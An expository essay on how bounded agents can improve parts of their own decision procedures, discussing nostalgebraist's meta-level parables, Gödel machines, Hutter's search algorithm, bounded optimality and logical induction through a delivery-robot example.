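# Piecemeal self-modification of an agent's decision procedure

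## The question and where it comes from

In the theory of rational agents, self-modification is any change an agent makes to how it reaches decisions. The extreme case is a program that rewrites all of its code, and much of the formal theory deals with cases near that extreme. People and firms mostly do something more modest. They divert some effort from a job to finding a better way to do it, and leave the rest of what they do unchanged. It is less obvious than it seems whether this is a smaller version of the extreme case or a different kind of thing.

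Suppose a delivery robot sorts parcels, schedules its day and plans its routes each morning, then drives them. Its route planner takes an hour to plan forty stops, and the robot's processor can do nothing else during that time, so the parcels sit on the shelf. The robot could pause deliveries for an afternoon and use the processor to look for a faster planner. It might find one after ten minutes or find nothing, but customers would wait for their parcels in either case.

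The robot is a *bounded agent*, which means it has limited time, memory and computing power for thinking. An agent with unlimited computing power would find every route instantly and have no use for a faster planner. The robot's *decision procedure* is all the computation that leads from what it knows to what it does. The street map is part of what the robot knows, so it isn't part of the decision procedure. If the robot learns that a bridge is closed, it has new information but its decision procedure stays the same. A *method* is a part of the decision procedure that the robot uses for one kind of task, such as the route planner, the sorting routine or the scheduler.

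Work on the robot's tasks, such as sorting this parcel or planning today's route, is *object-level* work. Work on how the robot does its tasks, or on how it divides its effort among them, is *meta-level* work, which includes the afternoon's search for a better planner. The scheduler does both kinds, quite possibly with the same code. It does object-level work when it decides that the hospital gets its delivery before the bakery, and meta-level work when it gives route planning one hour of processor time and the search for a new planner four.

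An example of *piecemeal modification* is the robot replacing its planner while the sorting routine and the scheduler keep running as before. Shutting down and restarting with an entirely new control program would be *wholesale modification*.

Does piecemeal modification change the agent's decision procedure? In one sense it trivially does, since a robot's planner is part of its procedure and replacing the planner changes the procedure. The disagreement is about what produced the decision to look for a new planner. If one function makes all of the robot's decisions, then it made that one too, and an observer can ask how good it is at such decisions. If no such function exists, the decision came from some particular method, perhaps the scheduler, which the robot may never have checked for that purpose, and it is much less clear what an observer would have to assess.

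### Agents inside their world

The question arose among readers of the work on embedded agency, a research programme associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes agents that are part of their environment. Such an agent is smaller than the world it has to deal with, its parts resemble the rest of the world, and it can reason about and improve itself. In the usual textbook model, an agent stands outside its environment and has one channel for observations and another for actions, but an embedded agent has no such well-defined channels.

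Demski and Garrabrant treat these features as entangled. One link they draw is that an agent can improve itself *because* it consists of parts. The robot's planner is a file on a disk inside the robot's casing, and anything that can write to the disk, including the robot, can change how the robot plans. In the textbook model there is no such disk, and nothing the agent does in the world can affect its own reasoning.

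Demski and Garrabrant derive four subproblems from the four features: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can pass its goals to something else that will act for it, such as an improved later version of itself. Self-improvement therefore falls under robust delegation, which may seem odd to a reader who thinks of it as an agent getting better at one task, such as route planning.

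### Three parables

On 3 November 2019 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist shared a Tumblr essay, *"embedded self-justification," or something like that*, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He wrote as an outsider and said he could never tell whether MIRI's circle had overlooked what he was thinking about or had dealt with it years earlier under a name he didn't know.

Nostalgebraist's question came out of a debate about computational complexity. Some people argue that the hardness of many computing problems limits how capable a machine could become, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that it implies no useful limit. Nostalgebraist did not dispute Branwen's case. A machine could do what people do, only faster, and it could also search for better algorithms faster than people can. But he felt that he had meant to ask something else, and he told three short parables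 to work out what it was.

In the first, an agent spends a lot of its resources on one computation that feeds into its decisions. Its best algorithm takes O(N^n) time, meaning the running time grows no faster than the n-th power of the problem size N. The agent has designed algorithms before and suspects that a better one exists. To look for it, the agent must run the current algorithm less for a while. It does so and almost immediately finds an algorithm that takes O(N^(n−1)) time. For the robot with forty stops, going from the third power to the second would cut 64,000 steps to 1,600. If each step takes about as long in both planners, the morning's hour of planning shrinks to a minute and a half.

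The search looks like an obviously good choice. Nostalgebraist wrote "clearly", then put it in scare quotes with a question mark and asked, "Could you have anticipated this beforehand? Could you have acted on that knowledge?"

The second parable starts from the agent's success. The agent concludes that it needs a further procedure, above the one that guides its actions, to decide when and where to spend effort on improvement. In the depot this might be a small program that logs how much processor time each past search took and how much it helped, then picks the method to work on next. The program also uses processor time. In the parable this is well worth it, because all the agent's algorithms get faster and its decisions get better. Still, the new procedure is only a first draft, and the agent begins to wonder about the overhead. It shifts some effort from improving its ordinary procedure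 to improving the new one, and again finds a faster and better version almost at once. Nostalgebraist then repeats his two questions word for word.

By the third parable, the agent has a procedure for improving its procedure for improving its procedure, and so on, and has just decided that it needs a fourth "meta". It has not moved at the object level for a very long time, and a predator, which nostalgebraist describes as dumb and fast, eats it. nostalgebraist then repeats the two questions, this time about a disaster the agent might have anticipated.

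The parables are troubling partly because nostalgebraist never shows the agent doing anything plainly foolish between the first parable and the last. Each time, the agent takes the same kind of step for the same kind of reason, and the steps he describes in any detail pay off.

He then argued that limited resources force any agent to rely on some procedures that it has never tested against alternatives. He called these procedures the agent's *boundary*. He ended by asking whether there is any way to do the whole thing well, including the search for improvements, rather than in a way that only seems in hindsight to have worked. He also asked whether knowledge of how to do it well could be "small enough to fit inside the agent on which it passes judgment".

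He explained in the comments that he first became interested in how people might assess an AI system from outside. He assumed that if people are powerful enough to assess a proposed artificial general intelligence in some way, the system must be powerful enough to assess itself in that way too. If so, any limit on what an agent can know about how it improves itself would also apply to its designers.

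### The exchange in the comments

One commenter objected to the opening step of the second parable, in which the agent decides that it needs a separate procedure to govern changes to its decision procedure. The commenter pointed out that the decision procedure was already working at the meta-level when it reached that decision, because it was thinking about itself. The commenter asked why the agent would build a new procedure when the existing one could improve itself. On this view, a single procedure could make decisions about both itself and physical actions, so the agent wouldn't need a separate procedure for each level. Anything it learned about making decisions would also help it decide how to make decisions, and so on at each higher level.

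Nostalgebraist replied that he didn't understand the objection and suspected that his wording had caused the trouble. "Decision procedure" may have sounded like a single function that the agent uses for everything, with the parables describing changes to that function. He doubted that such a function was possible, because anything that worked in general would have smaller decisions inside it. He had meant only the ordinary case in which an agent spends less effort on some task X for a while and uses the freed effort to look for a better way of doing X, "where X isn't the whole of everything you do."

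The commenter conceded that the decision function might have a lot of internal structure, but maintained that some part of it can already reason about improving itself or the other parts. On this view, the agent already has a built-in way to anticipate whether an attempt at improvement is worth making, whether one calls that the whole function or a part of it.

The commenter and nostalgebraist could agree on everything that happened in the depot and still describe it differently. For the commenter, whatever the robot uses to decide whether to look for a faster planner is part of its decision procedure, so the procedure is being applied to itself. For nostalgebraist, the robot has stopped planning routes for some hours to think about how it plans them, and saying that the decision procedure modifies itself assumes a unity that the robot may not have.

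Nostalgebraist partly agreed with a related claim by the commenter, that an agent cannot ultimately justify how it spends its resources and can only use its abilities as well as possible and hope. He granted that this can amount to more than working through a fixed number of levels and then deciding arbitrarily at the next. But it seemed to him to threaten the embedded agency programme, because if the matter comes down to pragmatic judgement, he saw no way to make theoretically grounded assessments of agents as strong as us or stronger.

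### Three views

Three views of how the robot works come from this exchange and the literature around it. In the commenter's view, the robot has *one procedure that can rewrite itself* and that treats the search for a better planner as one more decision. The strictest version of this view is a *monolithic decision function*, where a single function makes all the agent's decisions. In nostalgebraist's view, the robot has *many methods* and improves them locally, one at a time, using whichever other methods it has.

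On the remaining view, self-modification is *delegation to a successor*. The robot hands its work to an agent that will exist after the change, and must decide whether that agent will do the work as the robot wants. A *successor* can be the same machine with altered code or a separate machine that the robot builds. Another participant in the thread gave a simplified example in which a robot thinks for an hour, writes the best code it can, and then runs it. For the original program, everything after the hour is part of the outside world, and choosing code means choosing the pattern of bits on a disk that would lead to the best outcome.

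These views differ on whether an agent can foresee the gain from improving a method. One reader of the post thought the first parable raised no special difficulty, since a better algorithm must at some point save as much time as the search for it took. The robot spends four hours searching and saves fifty-eight and a half minutes each morning, so it recovers the time on the fifth morning. But that calculation uses the new planner's speed, and nostalgebraist was asking about the moment before the robot had found the planner.

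They also disagree about the *regress of meta-levels*. Any procedure for improving procedures could itself be improved by a further one, and an agent that keeps adding levels ends up like the one in the third parable. The participant with the hour-long thinker suggested turning the levels into a loop, so that from some level on, a piece of code improves both the level below and itself. Nostalgebraist expected a bounded agent to stop at some untested procedure without full justification for stopping there.

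They also disagree about whether local improvements add up. Suppose the robot gets its faster planner and now leaves the depot an hour earlier, before the sorting routine has finished with the parcels. The new planner is better by any test of planners, but whether the robot is better depends on how its methods work together. An agent that improves its methods one by one may have no method for checking how they work together.

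## The view that one procedure can rewrite itself

Before the robot stops delivering parcels to look for a faster planner, it compares spending an hour on planning every morning with spending an afternoon on the search. The commenter's case for a single procedure starts from this comparison because the robot makes it without a separate program for meta-level work.

This shows that the robot has some meta-level reasoning, but not that the reasoning is good. The robot's scheduler may have found the idea of a better planner by luck, and a purpose-built program that logs past searches might choose far better. On the commenter's view, though, writing that program would be another improvement that the existing procedure chose to make.

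The commenter also argued that a single procedure can reuse what it learns at every level. The robot might waste time comparing delivery orders that differ by less than a minute, and so adopt a rule of stopping once the remaining options are nearly equal. A single procedure could apply that rule to deliveries, to choosing which method to improve, and to deciding how long to spend on that choice. A robot with a separate program at each level would have to discover the rule several times or copy it from one level to the next.

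When nostalgebraist doubted that one function could make all of an agent's decisions, the commenter replied that the part that reasons about the agent would be hard to separate from the rest. That part would probably be a rough approximation to logical induction, and nearly everything else the agent does would use it too. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The commenter gave more weight to another point, that it doesn't matter how the agent is divided into parts as long as some part can already judge whether an improvement is worth trying.

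This claim is weaker than the one nostalgebraist attacked, and easier to defend. It requires only that one part of the agent can affect every part, including itself, not that a single function makes every decision. The robot's scheduler would qualify if it could give processor time to the search for a better scheduler.

One version of the view is true but uninformative, because it fits a badly run robot as well as a well-run one. A computer's hardware applies the same fixed rule at every step to get from the present contents of memory to the next. Someone could call that rule the robot's decision function and insist that it never changes, because planners and schedulers are only data that it works on. In a related result, Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, treats an agent's solvers, evaluators and improvers all as changeable data and proves that computable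 revision of them, even of the improver, never takes the agent beyond the yes-or-no tasks that its starting resources could already compute. His classification ignores running time, so it doesn't limit how much faster the robot could become, which is the improvement the robot seeks.

The view therefore needs a standard by which the procedure judges changes to itself.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

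*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The machine has one life, divided into numbered time steps. In the usual version, its *utility* at any moment is its expected total reward from then until the end of its life. The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. The first is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor. In the robot, this program would handle everything the robot now does with parcels. The second is a proof searcher, which looks for changes to the software that the machine can prove useful.

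The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer has written into the initial software. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory. Others specify the resources each instruction uses, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, and how to calculate a utility from all this. The software also includes the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and probability, and axioms that describe the initial contents of memory, including the code of the problem solver and of the searcher itself.

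A program can contain a full description of itself, though this may seem circular. Schmidhuber notes that software can include a program that prints the software. More generally, Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can obtain and use their own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) start from the same theorem in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They construct programs that simulate and modify themselves, which they claim are formally equivalent to the Gödel machine.

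The searcher runs small programs called *proof techniques*, which write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as one that adds an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference, so it cannot add an invalid step. The searcher gives each technique a prior probability, which is higher for shorter techniques, and works in phases with increasing time limits. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase three, for one step, then gets two steps in phase four and four in phase five. No technique can delay the others for long, and one that would quickly find a useful proof eventually runs.

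Along with the proof, a technique writes a candidate program for changing the software, which Schmidhuber calls a *switchprog*. The machine runs the switchprog only if the proof ends in a *target theorem*, which has the form:

utility at time t if the machine switches at t > utility at time t if it does not

The theorem specifies a particular time, t, because checking a proof and preparing to switch take time, and a proof about one moment may be useless a few minutes later. When the searcher reaches a target theorem, a short routine tests whether enough time remains before t. If so, the routine waits until t and hands control to the switchprog, which may rewrite anything in the software, including the searcher. Otherwise, the machine keeps searching.

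### Why the rewrite counts as globally optimal

Schmidhuber proves that any change the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal". That sounds too strong for a machine that looks at one candidate at a time and takes the first it can prove useful, since a series of improvements can end at a local optimum.

His proof depends on the fact that a machine that doesn't switch keeps running its present software, including the searcher, which might switch to something better later. So the target theorem compares the candidate with every later candidate the searcher might find. Suppose installing a new planner would take up the robot's processor for ten minutes, and the searcher is about to find a far better one. Installing the first planner would then be worse than waiting, and the machine could not prove otherwise unless its axioms were faulty.

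The proof also covers how the change would affect all later changes. If a rewrite made the robot's deliveries faster but damaged its searcher, the loss of later improvements would count against the rewrite in the same calculation. Schmidhuber therefore says that all the "meta-levels" collapse into one. The machine judges a change to its searcher by the same theorem as any other change, so it has no separate program for improving the searcher, and no further program for improving that one. This is close to what the commenter had in mind, except that a mathematical proof replaces the agent's best judgement.

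Schmidhuber points out that the machine only needs to know which utility is higher, not the value of either, so it doesn't have to predict its whole future to make such a comparison. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to change the code, whatever the machine goes on to do with the time it saves.

That example is also piecemeal modification. Schmidhuber lists rewrites of many sizes. The machine might only change how it divides time between the problem solver and the searcher, or it might modify the problem solver without changing the searcher. It might add proved theorems to its axioms to shorten later proofs. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, it might delete the searcher. It may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the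 old one's standard.

He expects that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is eight in the evening, an agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should change its plans enough to set off now and leave the details of the route for later.

A single procedure differs from many methods in how much it must consider before making a change, not in how large the change is. A Gödel machine in the depot could replace only the route planner, which may be a single file, but it would first have to show that the replacement improves the whole robot's prospects for the rest of its life.

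### From the design to a working program

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink called its two programs the Solver and the Searcher, and added a Scheduler to divide time between them. The Searcher can also read and rewrite the Scheduler, so it can change how time is split between object-level and meta-level work.

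Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight to run the machine on. Some earlier languages let a program inspect and alter the interpreter that runs it. That interpreter could have another interpreter above it, and so on up a "reflective tower". In practice the tower has to end in an interpreter that no program can inspect. Sleight has only one interpreter, together with a stack of saved interpreter states. It goes up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and goes down by saving the current state on the stack. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". It gives the programmer the effect of endless levels with a single mechanism, much as the commenter supposed an agent could have.

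He also wanted the machine to control when it examines itself. A machine that may change any of its code, but only at two o'clock each night, has little control over timing. Sleight divides its work into such small blocks that an ordinary desktop computer of the time had about 50 million chances a second to stop and inspect itself. Steunebrink thought this solved the technical problem of access. He was still working on a formal description of the system that the machine could reason from, and saw possible theoretical hurdles there.

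One hurdle was Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. This creates the *Löbian obstacle*, a difficulty for any agent that wants to rely on a successor that reasons the same way.

A participant in the thread under nostalgebraist's essay, who didn't see why a single function should be impossible, sketched something like a miniature Gödel machine. In this example, the universe ends after a billion steps. The agent takes an action whenever it can prove that the action is good, and the program it uses to check for proofs takes up some of the remaining steps. It reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, with additions that depend on how many steps remain. The participant didn't explain the additions, but they are probably meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle by letting the agent trust proofs that it will make later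 in a slightly weaker system. The participant argued that if a faster proof checker exists, the agent can prove that it would do better with that one, and it switches when it finds the proof.

This agent needs no special procedure for changing its proof checker, which is one action among others. The example shows that a single rule can govern both what an agent does and how it reasons. But the agent has to find the proof with the slow checker, and the participant didn't estimate how many of the billion steps that would take.

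### Hutter's fixed division of time

Marcus Hutter, who worked at the same Swiss laboratory as Schmidhuber, had earlier taken a simpler approach to managing search time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a program that always spends a fixed share of its time looking for a better method and the rest running the best one it has. The program starts with a known algorithm for a problem, or just an exact specification of the answer, and runs three processes at once.

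| Process | Share of time | Work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the same problem within a provable time limit |
| B | 10% | Works out what those time limits come to for the input at hand |
| C | 80% | Runs the program with the lowest time limit found so far |

B is necessary because a time limit is a formula that has to be evaluated for each case. The robot's searcher might prove a limit, in terms of N, on how many steps a new planner needs for N stops, and B would then calculate that limit for today's forty stops. C runs its current program for one step, then restarts it and runs it for two steps, then four, and keeps doubling. Before each run, C checks whether A and B have found a faster program, so a slow one can't delay it for long.

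Hutter proves that for every program that provably solves the problem within a provable time limit, the whole arrangement satisfies

running time ≤ 5 × t + d × b + c

where t is that program's time limit for the input, b is the time it takes to calculate t, and c and d are constants that depend on the program but not on the input. Nobody needs to know the program in advance. If it exists and the proofs exist, A will come to them.

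The factor of 5 comes from the restarts and the 80 per cent share. Suppose A and B have already done their part and the fastest program has a time limit of 1,024 steps. In Hutter's scheme a program must finish in fewer steps than the run allows, so the 1,024-step run may be just too short, and C then needs the 2,048-step run. The runs from 1 to 2,048 add up to 4,095 steps, almost four times 1,024. (This counts the last run at its full length, as Hutter does, although the program would finish halfway through it.) C has only 80 per cent of the machine's time, so the factor is four divided by 0.8, which is five.

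Giving C a larger share of the time brings the factor down towards 4, but then A and B get less time and the constants c and d grow. In 2002, Hutter couldn't get the factor below 4. His later book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, has a version of the result with a factor only slightly above 1.

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two n×n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and the running time of another known method grows only as n^2.81. Nobody knew whether a method existed that took about n² log n steps. If such a method and the necessary proofs exist, Hutter's program is already at most about five times slower than that method, apart from a constant delay.

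The question in the first parable was whether the agent could have known that its search would be worthwhile. Hutter's program doesn't depend on knowing this, because it always searches, and the theorem limits how much slower this can make it than the best provable method. If the robot's present planner were already the fastest, the guarantee would allow an hour's planning to take up to five hours, plus the additive terms. If a much faster planner existed, the robot would eventually get most of the benefit, even if it had no reason to expect one.

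Hutter's program, however, replaces only the method that C runs. It never changes A, B, C or the shares of time between them, so it isn't a self-rewriting procedure. Schmidhuber made this his main contrast with the Gödel machine. A fixed searcher can never remove its own inefficiency, which the usual measures of complexity don't show because they ignore constants. A Gödel machine can start with Hutter's program as its problem solver and then improve the searcher too, if it can prove that the improvement is worthwhile.

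### The price of proof

The constants in Hutter's theorem are too large for his algorithm to be practical. His bound for c is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term that grows with L², where L is the length in bits of the proof that the better program works. For a proof of 100 bits, which is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, the first factor alone is roughly 10^32 steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about three million billion years to run them. Real proofs about route planners would be far longer than 100 bits.

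Hutter acknowledges this and describes two ways to lessen the problem. The proof search doesn't depend on the input, so a robot that plans a route every morning could continue the search from where it left off the day before, and the constant would add to its running time only once. Better theorem provers than a search through all possible proofs could also make the constant smaller. But he ends the paper by asking whether the search for the ultimately fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow for inputs of practical size, and he thinks his own algorithm is evidence that it does.

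Both designs also ignore any gain they can't prove. For Hutter this is partly an advantage. Some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of faster ones, and he avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that come with proofs. Schmidhuber grants that his machine must skip improvements whose value it can't prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because time runs out. This doesn't trouble him, since he thinks people can't do much in such cases either.

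That defence is hard to accept as it stands. If the robot times two planners on last month's routes and one is faster every day, it has a good reason to switch but no proof that the same planner will be faster next month. Schmidhuber can reply that the proof need only concern expected utility, so the axioms may contain probabilities and the machine may use what it has observed. The robot could then prove that the faster planner has higher expected utility, given its axioms about how next month's routes will resemble last month's. But someone has to write those axioms before the machine starts, and most of the doubt about the new planner comes from doubt about the axioms.

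Any automatic test that must handle every possible change and never approve a bad one will reject some real improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a "gate", a program that takes a proposed change and always returns yes or no. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So every gate must either accept some change that is not an improvement or reject one that is. The result also holds for a gate that only has to pick one improvement from a stream of proposals, and for one that flips coins and has to be right only two times out of three.

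Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for simple gates is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Schmidhuber had already given that theorem little weight because it concerns infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. The 2026 paper gives him some support. If the gate has to evaluate only a finite list of candidates, each over a run of limited length, it can simulate them all and make no errors as measured on those runs. But that measure can mislead, and the paper also describes a series of changes in which every step raises the score on limited runs and lowers the true score.

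We can't infer from this how many useful changes a Gödel machine would miss in a depot, where a better route planner has no reason to consult the robot's gate and do the opposite. A more practical problem is that proving things about large programs in an uncertain world is very hard. Most people who build self-improving programs now rely on tests instead. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, keep Schmidhuber's term but require only statistical evidence that a change is an improvement.

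Even when the Gödel machine can find its proofs, Schmidhuber is clear that its changes are "globally optimal" only relative to its axioms and the searcher it starts with. With a poor searcher, this is a low standard. Suppose the robot's searcher is so slow that it would find nothing else of use before the robot wears out. Switching to a planner that is 1 per cent faster is then much better than waiting, so the switch counts as globally optimal, even if a competent programmer would have needed only an afternoon to find one that was forty times faster. False axioms can also justify a bad change. If they imply that no bridge ever closes, the machine may correctly prove from them that it should adopt a planner that regularly sends the robot to the wrong side of a river.

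The machine can later improve its searcher and add theorems to its axioms. But it makes each change with the searcher and axioms it has at the time, and the designer supplied the first ones. It also doesn't prove anything about most of what it does from moment to moment. The searcher picks the next proof technique from a table of prior probabilities, without proving that this technique is the best one to try, because that proof would need its own search. These are small decisions inside the procedure that the full procedure doesn't make, and they were why nostalgebraist doubted that a single function could make all of an agent's decisions.

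## The view that a decision procedure is many methods

Nostalgebraist didn't spell out at length why a single function could not make all of an agent's decisions. He gave the reason in one bracketed sentence, which we can unpack into four steps:

1. A function that could make every decision an agent faces would need a lot of internal structure.
2. While it runs, the function does smaller things inside itself, and we could treat these as decisions too.
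3. Parts of the function make these smaller decisions. The whole function does not.
4. So the agent makes some decisions without the whole function, which contradicts the assumption that the function makes them all.

One could object that a procedure can apply the whole of itself to part of its work, but it cannot do this for every part. A route planner might split forty stops into two groups of twenty, plan each group with a copy of itself, and join the two routes. If it called a copy of itself before every step, though, it would never take a step. Eventually it has to compare two distances by some simpler method, and a few cases like that are enough for the argument.

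It is harder to say whether comparing two distances is a decision. If a decision is a choice of physical action, the comparison isn't one, and the argument fails at its second step. One function could then choose all the robot's actions while doing a lot of arithmetic. Nostalgebraist could reply with a less trivial example. Suppose the planner stops looking for shorter routes after an hour. It could have stopped after fifty minutes or continued for two hours, a bad stopping time means fewer deliveries, and the robot could change the rule. If the choice between the hospital and the bakery is a decision, it is hard to see why the choice of when to stop isn't. It is also the kind of choice an agent examines when it tries to improve a method.

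The argument therefore counts against a picture of how the robot computes, but it doesn't show that the robot's behaviour can't be written as a function. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate the two ideas. An *agent function* gives the agent's action at each moment for every possible history of observations, which may be no action if the agent is still thinking. An *agent program* is the code that runs on the machine and produces those actions. Every program, however many methods it contains, has an agent function, and two very different programs can have the same one.

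On these definitions, the robot's agent function stays the same even when the robot replaces its planner. The function covers the robot's whole life, so it already includes the afternoon of searching and the shorter mornings that follow. A single function does describe the robot, but no part of that function corresponds to the planner, so we can't use it to judge whether the planner was the right thing to change.

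### Why only the whole program has a score

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that a machine of limited speed could meet. Such a machine can't meet the standard of perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

An obvious fix is to require the agent to think about each decision in the best way, taking into account the time the thinking takes. The statistician I. J. Good suggested something like this in 1971. But choosing how to think also takes time, and finding the best way to think about a move is often harder than finding a good move.

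*Bounded optimality*, the standard that Russell and Subramanian propose, applies to programs. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest value of

V(l, M, E)

among all the programs l that the machine M can run. V is the expected utility of running the program, and E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with its probability. For a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the candidates are all the ways of filling about 67 million bits. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, with losses on time included. So some program always meets the standard, even if nobody knows which.

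This is why the standard doesn't score each decision separately. The rule of stopping after an hour may leave the robot with a poor route on some mornings, but it can still belong to the best program if every program that avoided those poor routes would lose more on other mornings or wouldn't fit in the robot's memory.

### Programs made of several methods

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has acted, the letters jam. The machine's program is a fixed list of methods, which they call decision procedures. They describe each method by only two numbers, its running time and its *quality*, which is the expected reward from doing what it recommends. The machine runs the methods in order. When time runs out, it follows the recommendation of the best method that has finished.

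Russell and Subramanian prove that if the machine knows the deadline, the best program consists of one method, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. One method is also enough if each second of thinking lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount. Several methods are worthwhile when the machine doesn't know how long it has.

The robot would be in that position if the depot door opened at a random moment in the next hour and the robot had to leave at once with whatever plan it had. Suppose a quick planner takes ten minutes and produces a plan worth 50 points, while a slow one takes thirty minutes and produces a plan worth 100. The quick planner alone has an expected value of about 42 points and the slow one 50. If the robot runs the quick planner and then the slow one, it has the quick plan from minute 10 to minute 40 and the slow plan after that:

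(30/60) × 50 + (20/60) × 100 ≈ 58

But if the door always opened after exactly thirty minutes, running the quick planner first would ruin the program, because the slow planner would finish ten minutes too late. The quick planner's code is the same in both cases, so its value depends on the rest of the program and on when the door opens.

Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best list. They prove that at least one best list runs its methods in order of rising quality, but forty methods can still form about a trillion such lists. Their algorithm builds up the answer in a table and takes on the order of a million steps if the methods take from 1 to 40 seconds. They tested it on a simulated mail sorter with forty neural networks, where slower networks were more accurate. The best list and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the list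 did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

They also prove a result about methods that come from learning. Suppose a learning algorithm supplies one method for each running time, and each is within ε of the best possible method with that running time. Suppose too that the estimates of the methods' quality are wrong by at most ε_q. Then, with high probability, the program built from these methods falls short of the best program by at most

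ε + 2ε_q

The estimation error counts twice because it can make the best list look worse than it is and another list look better. In the depot, if each planner is within 3 points of the best for its speed and each estimate is within 1 point, the whole program loses at most 5 points. This is encouraging for piecemeal modification, but it depends on a very simple arrangement in which the methods never use each other's results and earlier letters don't affect later ones. In other arrangements, improving a part can make the whole worse.

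When one method does use another's results, the program has to divide time between them. The robot might have an hour to read the addresses on its parcels and then plan a route. Spending more of it on reading means fewer wrong addresses but a worse route. Russell and Subramanian cite work by Zilberstein and Russell (1993) showing that the best division can be computed in time proportional to the number of components, as long as the components form a tree in which each passes its result to one other and uses results from at most a fixed number of others. Some programs with many parts can therefore manage time allocation if they know the total time.

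An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run a version designed for one minute, then versions for two minutes, four minutes and so on, much as Hutter's program doubles the length of its runs. Russell and Subramanian show that if each version is the best for its own deadline, the series running on a machine four times as fast does at least as well as a program designed for the deadlines the agent actually faces.

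Both sides of the exchange can cite the mail sorter as an example. For nostalgebraist, it is a working agent whose methods are separate pieces of code, any of which an engineer could replace. The commenter could answer that a replacement is an improvement only if it raises the value of the whole program. I think both are right, and they disagree mostly about whether to call the list of methods one procedure.

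The mail sorter doesn't improve itself, though, because its designer chooses the list and the learning algorithm is outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian call agents that learn one of the most interesting open questions. They expect that an agent too small to settle into one best configuration would have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

### A market in mathematical statements

In *logical induction*, methods gain and lose influence according to their results, and no designer ranks them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent.

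A statement can be about a computer program, such as the claim that a certain planner will finish planning this morning's forty stops within a million steps. The robot could find out by running the planner, but a probability may be useful before it spends the time.

Each day, a slow process adds proved theorems to a list. *Traders* are programs that take the day number and the price history and produce orders to buy or sell. One trader might buy shares in "this planner finishes within a million steps" whenever the planner is given fewer than fifty stops and the price is below 90 cents. If the planner nearly always finishes in time with that few stops, this trader makes money until the price rises.

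The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out each day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion. For any one trader, there are prices at which it places no orders. The reasoner combines many traders into a single large one, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader places no orders. Each trader has a budget that limits its losses, and it drops out if it loses the whole budget. If it makes money, it can place larger orders, which have more effect on the reasoner's prices. Influence therefore moves towards traders that have predicted well.

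Many statements remain unproved for a long time, some forever, so the theory needs a way to value shares in them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the theory does this using every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. If someone has proved that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most a dollar in total, even if nobody knows which is false.

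A reasoner that can think about its own probabilities must also handle statements such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". A trader should buy at 40 cents, when the statement is true, and sell at 60 cents, when it is false. If a trader could switch from buying to selling exactly at 50 cents, no price would stop it from trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither.

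If a reasoner meets the criterion, its probabilities become consistent in the limit, and it learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before it could check each statement by proof. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, it comes to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a distant digit is a 7. It also learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones.

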